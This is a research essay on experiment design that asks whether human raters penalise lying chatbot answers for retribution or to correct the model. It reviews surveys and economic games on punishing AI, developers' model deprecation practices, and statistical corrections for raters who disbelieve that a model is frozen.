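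An intuitive penalty is not necessarily retributive. A parent can scold a child for reaching toward a stove without stopping to think, and do it entirely to prevent future burns, while a judge can spend a week deciding on a sentence and choose it purely because the offender deserves it. Quick thumbs-down ratings would therefore be little evidence of whether raters are trying to improve the model. They might, however, help predict how raters respond to the futility message, since a rater who reacts without thinking about consequences is unlikely to reconsider because of one sentence telling them that the model cannot change.

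### Rejecting an offer and rating an answer

Rejecting an offer is a cruder measure than a rating. An offer of $2 has no quality apart from the split, and the responder can only accept or reject it, so responders can't record that an offer was bad but its proposer deserves no penalty. An equivalent of the separate mark would let responders accept the money and then decide whether to deduct money from the proposer.

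A rejection also changes what everyone earns. Turning down $2 out of $10 leaves both players with nothing, which some people prefer to being $6 behind, so a rejection may reflect a dislike of unequal earnings rather than a wish to punish. The bonus cuts in Molnar's experiment had the same ambiguity. Offers chosen by lottery would help to resolve it, as the computer's choices did in Zurich, but every proposal in the 2023 experiments came from a person or an AI. A low rating does not make the rater better or worse off than the chatbot, so a dislike of unequal earnings should matter less to raters.

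Unlike most paid raters, responders are also the victims of the unfairness they punish, so if they resemble the punishers in Zurich, they may have a stronger wish to punish than those raters do. Careless reading can be a problem with raters but is hardly one with responders, because a low offer is obviously unfair.

A rating experiment could follow the 2024 studies more closely by keeping their two sessions and replacing the offers with chatbot answers. In the first session, some raters would be told that their ratings will train the chatbot and others that it is frozen. In the second, all raters would be told that it is frozen. Comparing the groups in the first session would show what share of the penalty remains when raters are told the chatbot is frozen, unaffected by earlier training in the experiment. Comparing them in the second would show how much of the penalty former trainers carry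 over.

Many paid raters would already have trained models for a living, and assigning them to a condition cannot undo that experience. Researchers could at least test whether it matters by asking raters how long they have done this work and recruiting some people who never have. If experienced raters kept 90% of their penalty when told the model was frozen and newcomers kept 60%, habit could explain the difference, but experienced raters might also have stricter standards or have learned to distrust what clients tell them about how their data is used.

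## Surveys and games about punishing AI systems

Many people want to punish an AI system even when they doubt that punishing it would work. In the largest survey on the question, Americans thought on average that punishment would neither deter a machine nor satisfy retribution, but they still wanted a moderate amount of punishment. They also thought that machines can learn from their mistakes, so some may have wanted to correct the machine. Telling them that the model cannot change would remove that reason. Experiments with real money raise another difficulty, because people treat a machine differently depending on whether a human receives its earnings.

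### Wanting to punish without expecting it to work

Lima, Cha and colleagues recruited 3,315 US residents through Mechanical Turk for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Each read one case from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human had done something that could count as a legal offence. The text described the agent as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Respondents then rated the agent on four-point scales from 0 to 3.

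| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Respondents thought the machines were barely aware of their actions, but wanted to punish them more than half as much as they wanted to punish humans. Whether the machine had a body made no real difference, and respondents wanted to punish autonomous machines slightly more than supervised ones. The answers varied widely, and a significant number of respondents didn't want to punish the machine at all.

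Before reading the case, respondents assigned to a machine rated what punishing one would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that it would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or satisfy retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine cannot pay damages. The only positive average rating (0.55) was for the idea that machines can learn from their wrongful actions. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the US population, gave similar results.

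Lima and colleagues connect this pattern to what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap, in which people want someone to get what they deserve but a machine is not a fit subject for retribution. On that reading, respondents who say that punishing a robot would not satisfy retribution may well want retribution but expect not to get it, because a robot cannot suffer and owns nothing. The low average for retribution is therefore poor evidence of whether respondents have retributive motives.

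Some respondents did expect punishment to have an effect. Those who thought it would deter the machine wanted more of it (correlation 0.34), and so did those who thought it would satisfy retribution (0.28). The first correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in punishment, and the order of the questions may have inflated it, because someone who has just said that punishment works may feel obliged to ask for more. The deterrence question also covered only the machine's own future behaviour. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish an AI to teach other people that an action is wrong, and a respondent with that aim could, without contradiction, expect no effect on the machine.

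### Reform as a motive

Lima and colleagues think that reforming the offender may be the crucial part of people's desire to punish machines. This would resolve the apparent contradiction in the survey, because respondents who doubt that punishing a robot can deter it or achieve retribution could still see punishment as a way of fixing it, much as a rater might see a low score. If so, raters who learn that a model cannot change should lose most of their reason to penalise it.

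The survey data do not support this strongly. If people punish machines to reform them, those who believe most firmly that machines can learn should punish most. But belief in learning was unrelated to the punishment people chose (correlation −0.02), and with about 1,700 people in the analysis, the true correlation is unlikely to be above 0.03.

However, a machine that learns from its mistakes may not need punishment to learn. Some respondents may punish a robot more because it can learn, while others punish it less because it will learn anyway, and these effects would cancel out in the correlation. Respondents also had to imagine how a machine learns. Lima and colleagues point out that legal punishment does not reprogram a machine, and they want to know how people imagine one being reformed.

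An experiment could settle the causal question that the correlation leaves open. Lima and colleagues suggest that people might turn against punishing AI if someone made it clear to them that punishment will not deter future offences or satisfy retribution, and they call for research on cause and effect. The futility manipulation is a test of this kind, and it also rules out reform. It would be easy to run on their cases. Half of the respondents would read that the hospital can retrain its diagnostic system after the verdict, and half that nobody can alter the system again. If the average wish to punish fell from 1.42 to 0.90, over a third of it would have depended on the chance of correction.

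People may not believe that machines can learn. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that people think algorithms cannot learn from mistakes and therefore avoid their advice. This conflicts less with Lima's survey than it seems to, because the average of 0.55 there is only modestly positive, and "algorithm" may make people think of a fixed formula where "AI" does not. Raters who think of a chatbot as a fixed formula would see their penalty as futile even in the live condition. They would penalise equally under both messages, which would raise the retained share even if most other raters cared only about improvement. The experimenter should therefore also ask raters in the live condition whether they think the model will learn.

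### Paying to cut a computer's reward

Survey respondents can ask for punishment without giving anything up. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which punishing a computer cost people money. A computer program divided a shared fund unfairly. When participants discovered its "deceit", they were willing to give up some of their own reward if the computer got less too, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. *Our deepest sympathy* (2008), an essay on how people grieve over crashed computers, dates the experiment to 2004 and places it in research on computers as social agents.

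This is the closest evidence on machines to the lying chatbot in the drug example, because participants had caught a program deceiving them and paid to penalise it. But Ungless and colleagues give no figures and do not make clear whether participants thought the program might treat them better afterwards. The unfair split also left participants with less money than the computer, so some may have penalised it to narrow the gap.

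Ungless and colleagues see a conflict here between what people think on reflection and what they do on impulse, since respondents in Lima's survey did not expect retribution to work on a machine. They leave the conflict unresolved, and there is little research they could draw on. One earlier study included punishment in its measure of blame. It asked whether, after an accident with a self-driving car, the engineer should be punished, the company punished financially, and the car destroyed. Ungless and colleagues remark that destroying a car feels more like a punishment than deleting a copy of software.

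Their remark matters when raters are told that a model is deprecated. A rater with a retributive motive might feel that a withdrawn chatbot has already been punished and doesn't need a low score. The rater would then penalize it less, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the rater had cared about consequences. Ungless and colleagues cite research in which people did not see being turned off as inherently harmful, so raters may seldom reason this way. Experimenters could test this by comparing ratings of a model withdrawn because of its lies with ratings of one withdrawn on a routine schedule.

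### Who loses when a machine is penalised

When a participant cuts a computer's reward, someone keeps the money, but researchers usually don't tell participants who. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that 132 did not explain what happened to the machine's earnings.

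They then tested whether it matters. Of the 1,198 people they recruited, 899 made 30 choices each between two ways of dividing money with a partner. The partner was a human or a machine, and the instructions for the machine varied.

| Who gets the partner's money | Choices that favoured the partner |
|---|---|
| The partner, who is human | 29.9% |
| Another participant, through the machine | 24.3% |
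| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| No information | 14.5% |
| The machine keeps it | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

People were less than half as generous to a machine that kept its earnings as to another person, but most of this gap disappeared when the machine's earnings went to a human. In one of the two games, the partner first made a kind or an unkind move, and participants took this into account only when a human would get the money.

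This is only weak evidence that people do not punish machines for their own sake, because there was little punishment in the game at all. Participants mostly forgave even human partners who had been unkind. Von Schenk and colleagues also sorted participants into types, one of which they call spiteful because it prefers to be ahead of the partner. This type made up 11% of those playing with a human and 55% of those playing with a machine whose earnings went to nobody. Staying ahead of a machine regardless of what it did isn't punishment, though, and this type showed no significant reaction to unkind moves. Few people gave up their own money to destroy a machine's earnings.

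If a machine has no human beneficiary, punishing it may frustrate people who want the offender to lose something, because it has less to lose. But punishers may also have less reason to feel guilty about taking money from it. In research that von Schenk and colleagues summarise, 299 people gave machines an average rating of 26 out of 100 for needing or desiring money, compared with 83 for humans.

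When people aren't told who receives a machine's earnings, they make an assumption that suits them. Keeping money from a machine is easier to justify if nobody would have received it. Of the participants who had no information about the machine's earnings, 42% said afterwards that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of people who only read the instructions and had no decision to make.

Raters face the same gap, since nobody usually tells them who a low score hurts. One rater may assume that it hurts nobody and feel free to be harsh. Another may picture a manager at the company reading the bad ratings, and give a 1 to hurt the company through its chatbot. That second penalty is retributive, but it targets the developer, so freezing the model does not remove it. Lima and colleagues found that people also wanted to punish the machines' manufacturers and supervisors, and they ask whether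 punishing a manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish its machine. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan, whom Ungless and colleagues cite, doubts it, because victims can't simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

An experimenter can test whether raters are punishing the developer or the chatbot by varying what the separate mark costs the developer. The experimenter would tell some raters that each mark takes ten cents from a payment to the developer, and tell others that it takes nothing from anyone. If raters used the mark only when the developer would lose money, they were punishing the developer. If they used it equally in both groups, the chatbot is the more likely target, though some raters may only have wanted to express disapproval.

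### Unfair offers from an AI

Two recent experiments with the ultimatum game seem to give conflicting results on whether people treat a machine more harshly or more leniently than a person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT could take over the other player's decision. The other player was real and received the money either way. People were less trusting (62% sent money, against 74% with a human) and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding. As responders in the ultimatum game, they set a slightly higher minimum offer for ChatGPT than for a human, averaging 4.17 out of 10 units against 4.12.

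In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, by contrast, people were more lenient toward the AI. The 626 participants played a single round in which the other player, supposedly either a human or a recently developed AI, offered them 10 cents out of a dollar. They accepted the AI's offer in 49.2% of cases and the human's in 37.5%, a difference of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 19).

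The results differ partly because of who stood to receive the AI's share. In the 2025 experiment, rejecting ChatGPT's offer took money from a person, so participants had little reason to treat the offer differently from a human's, and the average minimum they would accept hardly changed. Participants in the 2026 experiment heard only that each player would earn its share, and many may have assumed that the AI's 90 cents belonged to nobody. If so, they would have expected a rejection to cost them 10 cents and hurt no one.

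The measures also differ, and both results could hold for the same people. For example, ten responders might all demand at least 4 units from a human. With an AI, one might accept anything, four still demand 4, and five demand 5. Their average minimum would rise from 4.0 to 4.1, but the share who would accept a single unit would rise from zero to 10%. The published data are consistent with something similar, because the minimums for ChatGPT were more spread out than those for humans. Each participant in the 2025 experiment also decided about both a human and an AI, and may have kept the two decisions close to be consistent, while each participant in the 2026 experiment saw only one partner.

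*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* proposes that people see an AI as guided by reason rather than feeling, and become more calculating themselves. Participants described the AI as more reason-driven, and those beliefs statistically accounted for the higher acceptance rate. But they reported the beliefs after deciding, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The study also allows that people may expect less moral behaviour from an AI, and so take less offence at a stingy offer from one. That explanation would suggest smaller penalties for a lying chatbot than for a lying person, but it doesn't predict whether raters would still impose those penalties after being told that the chatbot cannot change.

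More important for raters, half of the participants rejected the AI's offer, giving up 10 cents to do so. The researchers used a single round so that nobody would be trying to train the opponent. Rejections of the AI were 81% as common as rejections of the human. Still, participants were not told that the AI could not learn, so some may have hoped to teach it to make better offers. The researchers also suggest that people playing with an AI lose the wish to punish hostile intentions but still dislike unequal shares, in which case those who rejected the AI's offer were not punishing it.

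### Judgements of blame and paid punishment

How responsible people say an AI is may not predict how much they will spend on punishment. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra tested this in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), with human offenders who had taken advice from GPT-4 or another person. The offenders could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. A representative sample of 633 Americans then received 70 points each and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment. Each point they spent took 3 from the offender. After each decision, they divided responsibility between the offender and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the offender's) to 100 (all the adviser's).

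| Selfish offender who followed selfish advice | Advice from AI | Advice from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility assigned to the adviser | 35.7 | 37.8 |
| Points spent on punishing the offender | 4.33 | 4.35 |

Evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but did not punish the offender less when the adviser was human. Leib and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this gap. Evaluators may not have cared enough about the difference to pay for it, or may have given answers that sounded respectable. The responsibility question also drew their attention to the adviser, while the punishment question mentioned only the offender.

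The gap may exist because the difference in responsibility was so small, only 2 points out of 100. When offenders had acted selfishly against a human adviser's recommendation instead of following it, evaluators assigned the adviser about 22 points less responsibility and spent 1.86 points more on punishment. At that rate, a 2-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

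Of the 633 evaluators, 155 never spent a point on punishing anyone, yet they distinguished between human and AI advisers in the same way as those who did. This is a clearer sign that people who make similar judgements can differ in their willingness to spend points on punishment. A questionnaire about responsibility would not have separated the two groups, and in a rating experiment it might also fail to identify the raters who would give up part of a bonus to mark a chatbot down.

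Evaluators could not punish the AI itself. Leib and colleagues note that such punishment would be hard to arrange, since the results might depend on how the researchers presented the AI and what they did with its payoffs. A mark against a chatbot avoids having to give a machine money, but raters still need to know what the mark takes away and from whom.

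## Whether raters believe the model cannot change

A futility message can fail in four ways. Raters may not read it, may not understand it, may not believe it, or may guess what the experimenter is testing and try to oblige. The first three failures make penalties look more retributive than they are, while guessing can raise or lower the penalty. These errors can be large. For example, if 40% of raters doubt the message, a retained share that appears to be 70% may really be 50%.

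### Raters who skip the message

In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) used the ultimatum game again to study who reads notices about AI training. In the first experiment, they varied whether participants could choose to have their decisions train an AI for future participants, and whether they could read how the training would use their data. Most participants agreed to the training, and most did not read the details. Those who agreed without reading responded to offers much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers.

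However, the readers chose to read, and people who care about fairness may be both more curious about what an AI will learn and stricter about low offers. If reading had no effect and merely attracted strict people, the non-readers should have been more lenient than the uninformed group, which included both strict and lenient people. Suppose a quarter of people are strict and reject 70% of unfair offers, while the rest reject 50%. If all the strict people chose to read, the non-readers would reject 50% and the uninformed group 55%. The similarity between these groups is therefore some evidence that reading itself mattered, but an experiment could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

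Raters who skip a futility message rely on what they already assumed about how ratings are used. Suppose the penalty is 20 points among people who think their scores train the model and 10 among people who think they don't, so the true retained share is 50%. One group is told that its scores train the model, the other is told that they don't, and half of each group skips the message. If everyone who skips assumes that scores train models, the average penalties are 20 and 15, and the retained share appears to be 75%. If they all assume that nobody uses the scores, the averages are 15 and 10, and the retained share appears to be 67%. Either assumption shrinks the difference between the groups, so the penalty appears less sensitive to its consequences than it is.

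Longer explanations are unlikely to help. In Treiman and colleagues' second experiment, detailed notices produced about the same reading times and changes in behaviour as brief ones. A better method is to put a short message on its own screen and ask a question about it before the rating form opens, much as Crockett and colleagues did with their quiz. If raters can retry until they answer correctly, the experimenter doesn't have to exclude anyone.

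### What raters take "frozen" to mean

A rater may know that a model is frozen and still expect it to learn, because a frozen chatbot can adjust within a conversation. If the user in the drug case proves that the article doesn't exist, the chatbot may apologise and stop citing it. It may well cite the article again in the next conversation, since its parameters are the same, but a rater who reads only one conversation won't see this. The message should therefore say that the chatbot will not remember the conversation or receive the score.

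Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, studied how people judge whether a machine is learning. In their main experiment, 34 people recruited online watched six short videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing medicine across a table. After each video they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, and their estimates closely matched its actual progress. When they described how the robots learned, they mentioned feedback 81 times, exploration 59 times and reasoning 27 times. Only 12 statements denied that the robot was learning at all.

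Both robots were learning, so these counts do not show that people see learning where there is none. The participants had also read an introduction to reinforcement learning, and the researchers had asked them to think of themselves as teachers. Still, the accurate estimates suggest that a demonstration might convince raters better than an explanation. Raters could mark down a practice answer and then see the frozen chatbot make the same mistake in several new conversations. They would need to see more than one because a chatbot's answers vary partly at random, and a lucky improvement might look like learning. The live group would need a matching demonstration of a model that does improve, or the groups would differ in more than the message.

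Some raters may also think of a score as a message to the chatbot. Hilpert and colleagues describe work by Ho and colleagues in which people training a program used rewards to communicate with it, even when this slowed its learning. A technical statement about parameters may mean little to raters who think this way. The experimenter can check their understanding by asking them what the chatbot would answer tomorrow if a thousand people gave it the lowest score today.

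### What developers say about frozen and retired models

Developers' own documentation offers good support for the message that the model is frozen. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each ID that programmers use to request a model refers to a single version, whose parameters the company does not update. A changed model gets a new ID. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change", and it also offers names ending in "latest", which switch to a new model at each release.

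Most raters know a chatbot by its product name, and the model behind that name can change. Raters who remember the flattering version of GPT-4o saw the model change under the same name and then change back. Even programmers misjudge which names are fixed to one version, since Anthropic describes it as a common misconception that its undated model IDs always lead to the newest one. Anthropic also uses the label "legacy" for models that will no longer receive updates, which could suggest to a careful rater that its other models do receive them. Raters will find it easier to believe that the model cannot change if the message names the exact version and links to the developer's promise not to alter it.

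A model's behaviour can change even if its weights do not. Anthropic warns that it can change the systems around a model, such as its safety classifiers, and that this occasionally slightly changes what users see. A sceptical rater who is told that the weights are fixed could still think that enough bad scores would lead the developer to add a filter. Telling raters that the developer will never see the scores addresses this doubt.

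"Deprecated" is a poor word for the message to raters because companies use it for models that still work. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model has a retirement date but still answers requests, while a retired model no longer does. OpenAI makes the same distinction but calls the final state "shutdown". Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. It deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and plans to retire it on 22 January 2027. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. A rater who hears only that a model is deprecated may correctly conclude that there are still users to protect.

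Retirement is not always final either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers, and to programmers on request (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It has not promised this for other models, but it has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back (Anthropic, *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025).

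GPT-4o's retirement has been even more confusing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it was shutting the model down, users protested, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users could keep it. OpenAI (2026) then scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI, some business and education customers kept access until 3 April, and programmers can use two versions of it until 14 January 2027. So for most of 2026, a message that GPT-4o had been retired would have been true only of ChatGPT.

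This history gives raters a reason to doubt the message, and a reason to penalise even if they accept it. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o after hearing from users, and Altman said the company would consider how many people were using it when deciding when to retire it. Someone who dislikes a retired model might therefore mark it down to keep it retired, which is the incapacitation motive that the message is supposed to remove.

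Google Cloud describes its retired model versions as "permanently deactivated", which gives researchers a firmer basis for telling raters that a model cannot change. They would have to save the conversations before the retirement date because they cannot collect new answers afterwards. Raters may find the message more convincing because they would be judging saved conversations, similar to the recordings in the Tetris experiment.

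Raters have no comparable way to check a message about retraining, because only the developer knows which ratings it will use. If the model comes from Anthropic, retraining leaves the old version unchanged and produces a successor with its own ID, and raters might still hope to influence that successor.

### Why anyone would pay for the ratings

Even a rater who accepts these facts may wonder why anyone would pay for scores that cannot change the model. Unless the experimenter explains why, the rater is likely to guess that the scores will train something after all.

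Raters can be given true explanations for why someone would want ratings of a model that cannot change. Developers and researchers pay for evaluation as well as training. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes about a year of work in which annotators created conversations for testing language models. OpenAI advises customers who are leaving a deprecated model to send the same requests to it and its replacement and compare the results, so a customer might well want ratings of a model that is about to be retired. Anthropic says that there is still a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones, and it archives a report on each model it deprecates.

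However, each explanation gives the scores some consequence. Ratings that help a customer choose a replacement affect which model the customer's users get. Research on old models may influence how developers build new ones. Raters who want to put their disapproval on record may value an archive. The explanation with the fewest consequences is that the researchers want to know how people judge chatbot answers. This is true for both groups, so both messages can state it in the same words.

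Paid raters often have little way to check any of this. Rosenthal and colleagues at IBM compared annotators inside the company, who could talk to the researchers directly, with annotators at an outside service, who received all instructions and feedback through an intermediary. The inside group spent more time on the task and produced better conversations, but it also earned an hourly wage while the outside group earned a fee per task, so direct contact with the researchers may not explain the whole difference.

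An outside annotator who is told that a model is frozen can't check with the people who run it, and may distrust the claim as a result. But an annotator who has never seen their work have any effect may readily believe that it has none, and might instead doubt a message saying that their ratings will change the model. An experiment that measured disbelief only among raters told that the model cannot change would miss this doubt.

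### Suspicion and guessing the purpose

People who take part in online studies have some reason to be suspicious. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* recruited 2,508 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, for a harvesting game with three bots that were presented as people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), the researchers used AI labels although no AI took part, and told everyone so at the end. Someone who has just learned this may be slower to believe the next researcher's claims about an AI. The story that students were told about the recording in the Tetris experiment was also false.

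None of these experiments measured how much suspicion participants carried into later studies, so we cannot correct a rating study's results by subtracting a standard amount of disbelief. The researchers who ran the bargaining experiment set a useful limit by deceiving nobody about payment or "the consequences of their own choices". Falsely telling raters that the model cannot change would break that limit, because it would mislead them about the consequences of their ratings.

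Raters who believe the message may still guess its purpose. If they are told that their score can't change anything just before they give it, they may infer that the researchers expect leniency. Some may then reduce the penalty to be helpful, while others keep it to look principled. Showing each rater only one message makes the comparison harder to spot. The experimenter can also measure the problem by telling one extra group that the researchers expect people to be more lenient towards a model that can't change, and another that they expect people to be just as strict. If these explicit hints change the penalty by only 1 point, a wish to please the researchers probably can't explain a 6-point difference between the main groups.

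Separate questions can detect each of the four failures:

| Failure | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Did not read the message | What did the instructions say about how we will use your scores? |
| Did not understand it | If a thousand people gave this answer the lowest score today, what would the chatbot say tomorrow? |
| Did not believe it | How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that your scores will change this model or another one? |
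| Guessed the purpose | What do you think this study was testing? |

It is hard to choose when to ask raters whether they believe the model cannot change. If the experimenter asks before the rating, the question draws attention to the message and may give away the study's purpose. If the question comes afterwards, raters who have penalised the model may claim they doubted the message to make the penalty look sensible. One solution is to ask a random half of the raters before the rating and the other half after, and compare their answers.

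The experimenter can't infer from the ratings that raters disbelieve the claim that the model cannot change, because raters can also keep penalizing outputs out of habit or by applying a stricter standard, as the former trainers WashU describes may have done.

### A version without deception

Some researchers avoid the problem by promising not to deceive participants. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither* (2026) reports an experiment in which 600 people recruited through Prolific either gave or received advice about a donation, or made the decision alone. The researchers told everyone that the study involved no deception, and that anyone told they were chatting with a language model really was. Since everyone received this promise, the experiment can't show whether the promise made people more trusting, but making it has no downside for an experimenter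 whose messages are true.

Researchers can easily make the futile condition true. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) analysed 380 people's conversations with a companion built on one dated version of GPT-5.5. Researchers could collect answers from a version like this, which its developer does not alter, and keep the scores private. They could then truthfully tell raters that the model will not change and that nobody will train any model on their scores.

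A truthful live condition takes more work because somebody has to train a model on the ratings. Outside researchers can't do this to a commercial chatbot, and their options for training a private copy are shrinking. OpenAI is closing its self-service tool for customizing models, and customers can't start new training jobs with it from 6 January 2027. Researchers would need a developer's cooperation or a model whose parameters are public.

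With a public model, they could produce all the answers from one fixed copy and train a second copy only on the live group's scores. Both groups would judge the same answers, and both messages would be true. They could also tell raters that a random draw decides whose scores are used, which would explain why they pay for scores that train nothing. But telling raters about the draw would reveal the comparison they are making.

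Raters may also care less about a research model that few people will use than about ChatGPT. Their live penalty might then be so small that the retained share is impossible to estimate precisely. A deceptive message could name a famous product, and its live version could promise influence over millions of conversations. But any rater who looks up the product version can catch the lie, and may then doubt the researchers' other statements. Raters who penalize outputs only to change the model will look retributive if they don't believe that it cannot change, so the truthful message is the better choice even if it needs more participants.

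### Correcting for disbelief

Suppose the average penalty is 20 points in the live condition and 14 in the futile one, and 40% of raters in the futile condition do not believe the message. If these raters penalise just as they would have in the live condition, the whole difference of 6 points comes from the 60% who believed it. Their penalty must have fallen by 6 / 0.6 = 10 points, from 20 to 10. The true retained share is therefore 50% instead of 70%. In general:

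True retained share = 1 − (1 − apparent retained share) / share of raters who believe the message

The same two averages are compatible with very different motives, depending on how many raters believe the message:

| Raters who believe the message | Fall in their penalty | True retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 points | 70% |
| 80% | 7.5 points | 63% |
| 60% | 10 points | 50% |
| 40% | 15 points | 25% |
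| 30% | 20 points | 0% |

The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 800 raters, a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 94% for the apparent retained share becomes about 10% to 90% for the true share when only 60% of raters believe the message, even if the experimenter knows that percentage exactly. Making the message more convincing would help much more than any calculation afterwards.

The calculation must also account for doubt in the live condition. If 90% of the live group believe their scores will train the model and 60% of the futile group believe they won't, the share who believe their scores will train the model differs by only 50 percentage points between the groups (90% against 40%). The effect of belief is then 6 / 0.5 = 12 points. The penalty is 21.2 points among raters who believe their scores will train the model and 9.2 among those who don't, so the retained share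 falls to 43%.

Many raters will be unsure whether the model can change, though the discussion so far has treated belief as yes or no. Because giving a low score is free, a rater who only wants to improve the model may keep the full penalty even if they see just a 5% chance that the developer will still use the ratings to change it. This rater would probably answer that the message is true and be counted as believing it. Charging raters a few cents for each point they deduct makes a slight doubt less likely to sustain a penalty, since a small chance of improving the model may no longer be worth the money.

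### Harsh raters and the bias from excluding people

Dividing by the share of believers gives the right fall in points as long as disbelievers ignore the message. Turning that fall into a retained share requires a further assumption, that belief is unrelated to punitiveness. The calculation took 20 points as the believers' live penalty, but 20 is the average for everyone. In each row of this table, 60% of raters believe the message and the overall averages are 20 and 14:

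| | Live penalty of those who would believe | Live penalty of those who would not | Futile penalty of believers | Believers' retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers are milder | 15 | 27.5 | 5 | 33% |
| No difference | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Believers are harsher | 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 60% |

Raters who believe the message that the model cannot change may already be milder than those who don't. An angry rater may not want to hear that a penalty is useless, and someone who distrusts AI companies may both doubt the message and mark harshly. But believers could also be harsher, because people who know how chatbots work may find the message easy to believe and have less patience with invented references. To find out, the experimenter can have everyone score a different answer that contains a lie before they see any message, then compare the penalties on this practice answer between raters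 who later believe the message and those who don't.

Many researchers would exclude raters who do not believe that the model cannot change. One experiment in *For Me or Against Me?*, a set of studies on how people react to decisions made by AI, recruited 1,208 people and excluded 116 who could not summarise the scenario accurately, failed a manipulation check, or both. According to *To be or not to be in the sample?*, supporters of this practice say that it makes real effects easier to detect, while critics say that it undermines random assignment. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) side with the critics and show that the practice can seriously bias the results.

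The table shows how this would happen. If believers are milder than disbelievers, excluding the disbelievers from the futile group leaves an average penalty of 5 points there. The live group still contains both kinds of rater and averages 20, so the retained share appears to be 25% instead of the believers' real 33%. If believers are harsher, the same exclusion gives 15 / 20, or 75%, instead of 60%. Excluding disbelievers avoids this bias only when belief is unrelated to punitiveness, and in that case the simple correction works just as well.

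Excluding raters who doubt what they were told doesn't solve the problem, even if it is done in both groups, because the groups were told different things. A person who distrusts researchers may doubt either message, while a person who is sure that chatbots learn from everything will doubt only that the model cannot change. The exclusions would therefore leave different kinds of people in the two groups, and some of the difference in their penalties would come from that rather than from whether a penalty could affect the model.

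Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping every rater and calculating a range for those who would pass the check in either condition. Suppose that 90% of the live group and 60% of the futile group believe their message, and that anyone who believes the futility message would also have believed the live one. Then the raters who would believe whichever message they received make up two-thirds of the live group's believers, but the experimenter can't tell which two-thirds. The experimenter can average the ratings of the harshest two-thirds of those believers, then those of the mildest two-thirds. Apart from sampling error, the true live average for the raters who would believe either message must lie between these two results.

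Wang's experiment is a reasonable model for exclusions. It removed 16 of 396 people, eight from each group, for reasons such as duplicate entries and failed attention checks. It also checked whether the chatbot had followed its assigned style, but used that check only in supplementary analyses. A rating study could likewise keep raters who disbelieved what they were told and report the uncorrected 70% first. It could then give the corrected 50%, along with the 33% and 60% that would follow if believers were milder or harsher than other raters.
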